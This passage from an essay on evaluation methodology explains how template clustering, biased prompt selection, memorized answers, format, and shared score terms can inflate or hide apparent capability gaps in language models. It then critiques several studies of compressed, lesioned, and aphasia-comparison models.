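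Now suppose that the author of each test wrote ten templates, such as "A train leaves X at Y o'clock", and filled in each one ten times. A model that misunderstands a template will tend to fail all ten versions. If the intraclass correlation is 0.3, meaning that 30% of the variation in the results lies between templates, the variance of each average is larger by a factor of:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

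The standard error therefore rises from 0.063 to 0.122, and z falls to 1.6, with a p-value of 0.10. Each test provides as much information as about 27 independent prompts.

If the ten groups were instead the ten topics of a syllabus and the claim concerned only that syllabus, differences between topics would be part of what the test measures, not sampling error, and z would be 3.8. The data are identical in both cases, so an evaluator has to decide what the claim covers before calculating the error.

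Running the model ten times on every prompt doesn't help much, because extra runs reduce only run-to-run noise and the test still has just ten templates. Even removing all variation within templates would raise z only from 1.6 to 1.8. An evaluator who wrongly treated the 1,000 answers per test from these runs as independent would get a z of 10. Barr and colleagues illustrate the same error with a pet-food company that compares two recipes by weighing 56 meals. Only seven cats ate them, so the company knows much less about cats in general than it would from 56 independent measurements.

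Repeated templates also weaken claims that a model lacks a capability. If a model fails 100 independent prompts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would solve fewer than 3% of all such prompts. But if the 100 prompts are ten versions each of ten templates, and the versions of a template always succeed or fail together, the evaluator has seen only ten independent failures and can only be 95% confident that the model would solve fewer than 26%.

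The average can also hide differences between templates. A score of 20% could mean that M solves a fifth of the prompts in every template, or all the prompts in two templates and none in the other eight. In the second case, M can do some kinds of B task well. *A further look at the "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) discusses the corresponding problem in psychology, where only some of the items in an experiment may show the effect. Evaluators should therefore publish the score for each template as well as the average.

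### Prompts chosen for their results

Clustered standard errors account for similarity among prompts, but they can't correct for a biased choice of prompts. Benchmark developers often keep only the questions that an existing model got wrong, since questions it can already answer won't show much progress. This filtering penalizes models that make the same mistakes as that model.

Imagine that an old model and two new ones each answer 60% of a large pool of questions correctly, and the author keeps the questions that the old model failed. If two models have the same overall score, and φ is the correlation between their right and wrong answers, then:

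new model's score on the remaining questions = original score × (1 − φ)

A new model from another developer, whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the old model's, will score 48% on the remaining questions, while a close relative of the old model, with a correlation of 0.5, will score only 30%. If the author filtered B but not A, the relative would appear to be specifically weak at B. Filtering both tests with the same model reduces the problem, although the errors may be more closely correlated on one test than on the other.

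An evaluator who expects M to fail at B may also bias the prompts unintentionally, by writing awkward questions for B or adding questions until the gap looks convincing. In the template example, keeping only the five of B's ten templates on which the model did worst would lower its score from 60% to roughly 38%. With a new set of templates, the score would return to about 60% on average. To avoid this bias, someone who doesn't know which result the evaluator expects should write the questions, and the evaluator should fix the final set before testing M.

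Prompts that a model saw in training raise its score. If M really can answer only 62% of new questions like those in A, but it has memorized the answers to half of the questions in the test, its expected score is:

50% × 1 + 50% × 0.62 = 81%

That is M's actual score on A. On new questions, M would score 1.8 standard deviations below average, almost as low as its −1.9 on B, so the gap would nearly disappear.

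An uneven mix of topics can have a similar effect without any leaked answers. If 70% of a science test is biology and three other subjects make up 10% each, a model that scores 90% on biology and 50% on each of the others gets 78% overall. A model that scores 70% on every subject gets 70%. If the four subjects had equal weight, the first model would score 60% and rank below the second, which would still score 70%.

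Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, looked for this problem in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models. They grouped questions to which a model responded with similar predictions and calculated a score called harmony, which is high when the groups are similar in size and the model is about equally accurate on each. The science benchmark ARC-Easy consisted largely of questions about biological concepts, which outweighed physics, chemistry and geography. When the researchers removed questions that were too similar to others, accuracy changed significantly on benchmarks with low harmony but stayed stable on those with high harmony. Part of this contrast may come from the method, because they removed up to half the questions from the least harmonious benchmarks and as few as 5% from the most harmonious.

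### Format, length and wording

If A and B use different formats, the formats alone may explain a gap between them. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, compared the scores of 32 models on 88 benchmarks. Rank correlations were high overall, but they depended more on question type and benchmark family than on what the benchmarks were supposed to measure. For instance, scores on the MMLU benchmark's history test correlated more closely with scores on its chemistry test than with scores on a history test from another source.

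One explanation the researchers suggest is that developers may have trained a model on questions like those in one benchmark family. Another is that all the tests in a family may require the same skills in reading and following instructions. Whatever the cause, the correlation between two multiple-choice tests may be higher than the correlation between a multiple-choice test and a written one.

Wu and colleagues also tried to measure the overlap between benchmarks without using their scores directly. For each benchmark, they searched a large collection of ordinary text for the words whose predictability to a model best forecast that model's score. They then compared benchmarks by how predictable these words were to the models. Correlations averaged 0.285 between benchmarks with the same purpose and 0.087 between those with different purposes, and format no longer made a significant difference.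 This is promising, but picking a few words from so much text to fit the scores of 32 models could easily capture some chance patterns.

An evaluator can separate format from content by testing both subjects in both formats. In the invented results below, each number is M's standardized score.

| Format | Subject A | Subject B | Gap between subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
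| Written answer | −1.7 | −1.9 | 0.2 |

An evaluator who tested A with multiple choice and B with written answers would see the same gap of 2.0 for M as before. The full table shows that M is about equally good at both subjects, but much better at choosing answers than at writing them.

Differences in prompt length can also distort the comparison. If B's questions are several pages long and A's are one sentence, a model that loses track of long texts will seem to lack B. Evaluators sometimes report that the lengths of the two sets "did not differ significantly", but with few prompts even a large difference can be non-significant. Reporting the difference itself, or including length in the statistical analysis, is more informative.

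Small changes to the prompts also matter, as Li and Ni's reversals between pairs of models showed. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) replaced a few repeated sentence frames with hundreds of distinct sentences, and the estimates for two of its four models fell by about a third.

Evaluators often respond by searching for the wording that gives the best score. This is reasonable for a regulator who wants to know whether any user could get dangerous help from M, but it creates false gaps unless every model gets the same search on both tests. If wording changes a model's score on A with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten wordings will score about 8 points above the average wording. The search alone would then raise M's score by 0.8 standard deviations on A, even if M had no unusual ability.

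### Designing a better prompt set

The most direct check on a prompt set is a second set written independently. Two teams could each write a test of A and a test of B without seeing the other's questions. If M really is weak at B, it should show a clear gap in all four pairings of a test of A with a test of B. Across the comparison models, the two tests of B should also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a test of A. The MMLU history test failed this kind of check in Wu and colleagues' data. Independent teams may still share assumptions, for example if both take their questions from the same textbooks.

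Using the same templates for both tests can make the comparison more precise. In the earlier example, if templates that suit the model on A also tend to suit it on B, with a correlation of 0.8, much of the template effect cancels and z rises from 1.6 to 2.7. Raaijmakers and colleagues point out that matching items also changes which statistical test is correct. The evaluator has to analyze the matched pairs, because a test for unrelated prompts would lose the added precision. Some capabilities, such as writing poetry and proving theorems, can't share templates without the prompts becoming artificial.

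Held-out prompts, which the evaluator writes after M's training has ended or keeps private, protect against memorized answers. The evaluator must also give the new prompts to the comparison models. Private prompts may stop protecting against memorization if the evaluator sends them to a company that could train later models on them.

Clustered standard errors are easy to calculate when every template has the same number of prompts. The evaluator averages the results within each template, takes the standard deviation of those averages and divides it by the square root of the number of templates. With ten templates per test, a t-distribution is more accurate than the normal distribution and gives a p-value of 0.12 instead of 0.10 in the example. Deciding what counts as a cluster is harder. Prompts from different templates can still share a source text or an author, and grouping only by template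 would ignore those connections.

### Splitting the variance by source

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, helps researchers decide what kind of additional testing is worth doing. It divides the variance in scores among its sources, such as templates, individual prompts, repeated runs and real differences between models. Researchers can then predict how reliable a different test design would be.

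In the earlier example of unreliable gaps, the variance among ordinary models was 0.4, of which 0.2 was real and 0.2 was error. If all the error comes from the models' fit with the prompts, and the intraclass correlation of that fit is 0.3, then in a test with ten templates of ten prompts, templates account for 0.162 of the error variance and individual prompts for the other 0.038. The first part is inversely proportional to the number of templates and the second to the total number of prompts, which gives the following predictions for a new design.

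| Design of each test | Total prompts | Error from templates | Error from individual prompts | Reliability of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 templates, 10 prompts each | 100 | 0.162 | 0.038 | 0.50 |
| 10 templates, 100 prompts each | 1,000 | 0.162 | 0.004 | 0.55 |
| 100 templates, 1 prompt each | 100 | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.79 |
| 100 templates, 10 prompts each | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.91 |

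Writing 100 different prompts is far better than writing 1,000 from the same ten templates.

With the same figures, a common check can overestimate reliability. An evaluator might split each test in half, calculate every model's gap in both halves and see how well the gaps agree. If both halves contain prompts from all ten templates, the templates' chance effects on each model's gap will appear in both, and the estimated reliability of the full test will be about 0.91. Putting five whole templates in each half gives the correct figure of 0.50.

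Twenty comparison models and ten templates are too few to estimate these variances precisely, so the predictions are rough. The predictions also describe ordinary models, and M may be unusually sensitive to wording, which only repeated tests of M with different wordings can reveal. The analysis covers only the sources of variation that the evaluator varied. If every prompt was in English, the reliability figure does not show whether M's weakness at B would also appear in French.

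## Published dissociation claims about language models

The best-known dissociation claim about language models is that they are better at language than at thinking. Mahowald and colleagues argued in 2024 that models had come close to people in formal competence but remained patchy in functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as which verb form goes with a plural subject. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get something done, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world and a grasp of the situation.

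Their article reviewed other people's experiments, so it has no single design or p-value to examine, and the models it discussed are now old. Saldaña Ulloa tried the comparison again on six small models from the open Pythia series. The largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 82.4% of the time. It averaged 75.7% on three functional tests, which covered physical common sense, keeping track of a situation and spotting absurd statements. The 6.7-point difference remained after controlling for item difficulty and length. But all six models belong to one lineage, so the comparison can't show whether such a gap is unusual. It also included no human scores.

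Two studies from 2025 tested whether models use separate mechanisms for formal and functional linguistic competence. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov searched five models for the circuits behind ten tasks. A circuit is a minimal set of connections that can do a task by itself. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with one another, so the low overlap did not by itself show a dissociation. A second measure, how well one task's circuit could perform another task, did separate the formal tasks from the functional ones.

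AlKhamissi and colleagues, in *The LLM Language Network*, used a method from neuroscience to find units that respond selectively to language in 18 models. Disabling these units badly damaged performance on language tasks, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did not, so the number of units disabled doesn't explain the damage. A dissociation would also require some other ability to survive when the language units are disabled. The researchers found specialized units for reasoning in some models but not in others.

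### Compressed models that write words they can't define

Quantization compresses a model by storing each parameter with fewer binary digits, or bits. Singh and colleagues tested 27 quantized models with between 0.35 and 14 billion parameters. The strongest compression reduced each parameter from 16 bits to about 2.6. They gave every model two tasks for each of 429 rare English words, such as "dirge":

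- Inclusion (measure A): write three sentences on a given topic that include the word. The model succeeds if the word appears.
- Definition (measure B): define the word in one sentence. A program checks the answer against a list of about seven acceptable synonyms or phrases.

The clearest result came from Granite-4.0-H-1B, which has about one billion parameters.

| Measure | Before compression | After compression | Odds before | Odds after | Odds after ÷ odds before |
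|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 91% | 89% | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Definition | 84% | 48% | 5.4 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

Their interaction test compares the factors by which compression multiplied the odds of success on the two measures. The ratio would be 1 if the factors were equal, but it was 0.17 ÷ 0.80, or 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.31. The calculation allows for each word appearing several times in the data.

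Of the seven models with fewer than two billion parameters available at the strongest compression, six had a significant interaction in the same direction, with ratios between 0.19 and 0.58. No model with seven billion parameters or more showed a significantly greater loss on definitions. Three mid-sized models failed almost completely at both tasks after compression, so they showed no dissociation.

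Each model was compared with itself, so differences in training data can't explain why its score fell. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for Granite, which lost 179 definitions and gained only 21. The marking program rejected many correct definitions, but two other language models graded all 98,409 definitions and agreed 96% of the time. Replacing the program's grades with those of the first grader changed the measured losses in the small models by at most eight percentage points.

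However, the interaction is removable because Granite's scores fell on both measures. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mainly on two controls that use only the definition measure.

The first control compares rare words with 100 common ones. Granite lost 44% of its correct definitions of rare words but only 12% of its correct definitions of common words, and the loss for common words was not statistically significant. The difference between rare and common words was significant in six of the eight models with fewer than two billion parameters (for one of these, the strongest compression available was milder than for the others). These models therefore hadn't simply lost the ability to write a definition that the program would accept.

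The second control tests whether, among the rare words, losses increase with rarity. Of the words Granite defined correctly before compression, it lost 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third. This gradient was significant in six of seven small models. Part of it may be regression to the mean, since correct answers about very rare words are more likely to be borderline ones that any disturbance would change. When the researchers included words the models had initially got wrong, the gradient was significant in only two of the seven.

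Neither control shows that inclusion and definition depend on separate abilities, because neither involves inclusion. They also don't fully rule out the problem of scale. Rare words are harder to define, so a loss of one general ability should affect them first, just as a patient may read common words but not rare ones. LFM2-700M's results are harder to explain this way. Its performance at defining rare words fell by 42% while its performance on common words rose slightly, and no change of scale can turn a rise into a fall. But the test used only 100 common words, so it could have missed a small decline.

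The published scores give better evidence that a single ability doesn't determine both defining and including rare words. After compression, Phi-4-mini defined 52% of the words and included 59%, while LFM2.5-1.2B defined 37% and included 93%. Each model beats the other on one measure by far more than chance would explain with 429 words. This crossover would remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores on each measure.

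But inclusion is a very easy test of word knowledge. The word is in the prompt, so the model only has to copy it, and the program doesn't check whether the sentence makes sense. Granite wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe" and got full credit. One model's inclusion score even rose after compression, from 60% to 71%, because it had started to repeat the word mechanically. The results therefore show that a model can keep copying words while losing many of their definitions, but not that it can still use those words correctly. Granite also continued to define almost half of the words, so its ability to define them was weaker than its ability to include them, but not absent.

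### Damaging one component at a time

Quantization affects nearly the whole model, so it provides little evidence about which parts do what. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) studied five models from three families, all with about one billion parameters. They damaged one component of one layer at a time by setting between 25% and 100% of its weights to zero. Each component belonged to either the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier words, or the feed-forward mechanism, which processes each position in the text separately.

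The damaged models responded to 20 prompts, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 112,426 of their outputs for 21 symptoms of aphasia. Damage to the feed-forward components caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, compared with 56.8% for attention. Feed-forward damage led to more unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word forms.

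To compare all the symptoms at once, the researchers squared the difference in each symptom's rate, added the squares and took the square root. The resulting distance was 3.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 2.5 to 5.7. That interval alone can't show that the difference is real, because a distance is never negative and random error alone makes it greater than zero. A sign-flip test gives better evidence (p = 0.0004). It takes pairs of lesions matched for model, layer and severity, and reverses the difference in randomly chosen pairs to estimate how large a distance chance would produce.

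The pattern remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so more severe damage alone doesn't explain it. It also remained with a different model doing the scoring and with different random choices of weights. The overall direction of the difference was the same in all five models and on 18 of the 20 prompts.

They also report, less convincingly, that symptom profiles from different families had an average cosine similarity of about 0.94, where 1 means that the symptoms occur in identical proportions. But with an average of about 1.4 symptoms per response, a distance of 3.7 points implies that the attention and feed-forward profiles had a similarity of at least 0.99. A similarity of 0.94 between families therefore doesn't show that they share the small difference between attention and feed-forward profiles.

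The two kinds of damage have partly opposite effects within the same models, so a single resource explains them poorly. But the differences are small (the largest reported is about two percentage points), and neither kind of damage destroyed one set of abilities while leaving another intact. We would expect this if both mechanisms contributed to both kinds of ability in slightly different proportions. Damaging a single layer of a seven-billion-parameter model produced no detectable symptoms. Roll and colleagues caution that removing weights can put a model in a state that never occurred in training, so they treat the results as a stress test and not as a description of what each component normally does.

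### Two scores with a term in common

Some people with brain damage can write but not read, and others can read but not write. Saldaña Ulloa asked whether comprehension and production could be similarly separated in language models. Three attempts to test this failed, and the paper explains why.

The first design counted a model as comprehending a word if the model gave the correct word a higher probability than one competitor. It counted the model as producing the word if the model gave it a higher probability than every other word it could write. For words that the model handles as single units, any model that passed the production test therefore also passed the comprehension test, so the design could not have found a model that produced a word without comprehending it.

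The second design disabled one component at a time and subtracted the loss in production from the loss in comprehension. The two losses first had to be put on a common scale, which was difficult because a few components caused far larger losses than the rest. In GPT-2, the largest loss in production was more than 100 times the median. Three ways of standardizing the losses all gave an index that mostly measured the loss in production, and each identified the components that did the most damage overall as having selective effects. Replacing the losses with ranks solved this problem, but the largest difference in ranks expected by chance was then 0.96 out of a possible 1, so even the largest possible effect would barely exceed chance.

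The third design asked whether components that harmed comprehension also tended to harm production. It used the logarithms of three probabilities:

comprehension = a − b

production = a − c

Here a belongs to the correct word, b to the competitor, and c to the word the model rates most probable. Both scores contain a, so anything that lowers the probability of the correct word lowers both, even if b and c are unrelated.

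We can calculate how much correlation this creates. If the remaining parts of the two scores are unrelated to a and to each other, then:

correlation = √(share of comprehension's variance due to a × share of production's variance due to a)

If a, b and c vary independently by the same amount, a accounts for half the variance in each measure and the correlation is 0.5. In Saldaña Ulloa's data, changes in a accounted for 57% of the variance in damage to comprehension and 96% of the variance in damage to production. From those shares, the formula gives a correlation of 0.74 even if nothing else connects the two kinds of damage.

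The study found correlations of 0.22 to 0.48 when it compared components that did similar amounts of damage overall. Adjusting both scores left a correlation of 0.13, which was barely distinguishable from chance. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim that comprehension and production fail together.

A shared term can also mislead someone looking for a dissociation. Subtracting the production score from the comprehension score gives (a − b) − (a − c), or c − b. The term for the correct word, a, cancels, so a large gap would not show how well the model knew that word. The same problem can arise whenever an evaluator adjusts A and B by the same noisy number, such as a model's score on a general test, because random error in that number moves both adjusted scores in the same direction.

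These scores can't show whether comprehension and production are separable in language models. Longer answers marked against a reference might be a better test.

### One pass among 300 checks

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) examined claims that the internal representations of language models resemble human brain activity. Researchers usually support such claims by using a model's representations to predict brain recordings from people listening to speech. Jia also removed particular features from the representations to see whether the predictions got worse in specific ways. Jia ran 300 checks for a double dissociation between pairs of effects, and one passed.

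A single pass is weak evidence after so many attempts. For example, if a pass required two independent effects, each with a 5% probability of appearing by chance, each check would pass by chance 0.25% of the time. The probability of at least one pass in 300 checks would be 53%. Jia doesn't present the pass as a discovery.

In the rest of the study, the language model's features predicted brain activity better than a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but none of these results held up against the strictest controls. Those controls included random features with the same number of dimensions and the model's real features shifted in time. A shifted feature no longer matches what the person is hearing, so if it still predicts brain activity, it must do so through something else, such as slow changes shared by the speech and the brain recordings.

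Jia checked that the test could produce a positive result. Artificial data with a planted signal passed every stage. In one dataset, brain recordings also matched other recordings from repeated sessions, but in another, recordings from different people failed the equivalent check.

These checks don't measure how weak a real effect must be for the procedure to miss it. A full pass requires meeting six conditions. If a real effect had an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all six only 26% of the time. The failure of every model is therefore good evidence against the particular claims Jia examined, but weak evidence that no resemblance exists.

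### When one result is significant and another isn't

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared 88 people who had aphasia after a stroke with a damaged version of LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images as well as text. The people and the model named the same 175 pictures. The researchers damaged the model by adding random noise to its weights, and they repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds.

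The researchers sorted the responses into eight categories. For each category, they calculated the correlation across pictures between how often patients gave that kind of response and how often the model did. Because the model has no component for the sounds of words, they predicted that it would resemble patients in errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", but not in formal errors, such as "mat" for "cat", or in neologisms, which are invented words unlike the right answer.

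Six of the eight correlations were statistically significant. As predicted, the two exceptions were the correlations for formal errors and neologisms. Yang and colleagues conclude that people find words and assemble their sounds in separate stages.

A significant correlation and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. With 175 pictures, a correlation of 0.16 is significant (p = 0.03) and one of 0.13 is not (p = 0.09). The difference of 0.03 is less than a third of its standard error, which is too small to support any conclusion.

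Yang and colleagues give a confidence interval for each correlation but do not report a test of the differences between correlations that accounts for the choice of pictures. The last column below is an approximate calculation from their numbers. It treats the correlations as independent, although they come from the same pictures.

| Kind of response | Correlation between patients and model | 95% confidence interval | p-value for difference from formal errors |
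|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.61 | below 0.001 |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 0.001 |
| No response | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.54 | 0.002 |
| Mixed (related in meaning and sound) | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Nonword | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Semantic (error of meaning) | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Formal (error of sound) | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 | – |
| Neologism | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 | 0.8 |

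The differences from the top four categories are probably real. The evidence is weakest for semantic errors, which is a problem because the contrast between meaning and sound is central to the claim. A proper test would repeatedly draw 175 pictures at random, allowing repeats, calculate both correlations each time and count how often the difference disappeared. This would take little extra work because Yang and colleagues already drew such samples for the separate intervals.

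They emphasize instead how consistent the results were across seeds. Formal errors did not reach significance with any of the 50 seeds, while the six other categories reached it with all 50. But every seed used the same pictures and patients, so this agreement shows that the noise added to the weights hardly matters. It doesn't show that another set of pictures would give the same result. The same objection applies to their layer-by-layer comparison of the two groups of errors, because its confidence intervals reflect only differences between seeds. They also report the smallest gap at the most important layer as 0.09 in one place and about 0.30 in another.

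The analysis by layer also contains evidence against the claim. When the damage was in layer 19, the correlation for formal errors was 0.27. With 175 pictures, this has a p-value of about 0.0003, which remains significant after correcting for the search across 40 layers.

The six significant correlations are not six separate pieces of evidence, because the eight rates for each picture add up to 100% and so can't vary independently. Some of the correlations may also have a common cause. If a picture is hard to recognize, patients and the model will both make more errors of several kinds.

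The pattern also depended on the software. When Yang and colleagues ran the same model through a second program, the number of categories with a significant correlation fell to the level of four smaller models, which had one or two each. Most errors under this program were unrelated words, and several other kinds were too rare for their correlations to be calculated. The researchers accept that they can't use these runs to compare models by category. But if the pattern came from something the model lacks, it should appear whichever program runs the model.

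### Comparing models and changing one

An evaluator who compares M with 20 other models observes existing differences. M may differ from the others in size, training data and developer, and the comparison can't identify which of these produced the gap. But it shows how common such gaps are among models that people build.

Singh and colleagues compressed each model, so they can attribute its loss of definitions to compression. They can't be as sure why larger models lost less, because the models differ in more than size. Among the 23 models that still worked after the strongest compression, the rank correlation between size and how well models retained definitions was 0.72. When they compared the smallest and largest members of six families, the larger one lost less in five. If size made no difference, the larger model would lose less in at least five of the six families about 11% of the time.

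The effect of an intervention also depends on the exact method. Singh and colleagues tested two compressed versions of Llama-3.2-1B from different suppliers. One lost 61% of its correct definitions and 34% of its inclusion score, while the other lost 44% and 11%. A claim about how compression affects this model would have to cover both versions.

Testing 429 words gives a precise estimate for each model but doesn't help with generalizing to other models, and the eight smallest models come from only four lineages. An intervention on one model also doesn't show how rare the resulting gap is, which would require a comparison with randomly damaged copies of that model.

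An intervention can explain a correlation that observation alone can't. If skills A and B improve together across models only because every company works on both, removing B from one model needn't affect A. If the two share a mechanism, removing B should usually make A worse too. Worse performance on A isn't conclusive, though, because a crude removal may damage unrelated skills.

The two kinds of evidence can also conflict on whether A requires B. A model might need B to learn A but not to keep using it, just as a child may count on their fingers while learning sums and later stop. Removing B from a finished model would then leave A intact, even though no model could learn A without first learning B. Researchers would have to train models without B, or find some that never learned it, to test whether a model can acquire A without B.
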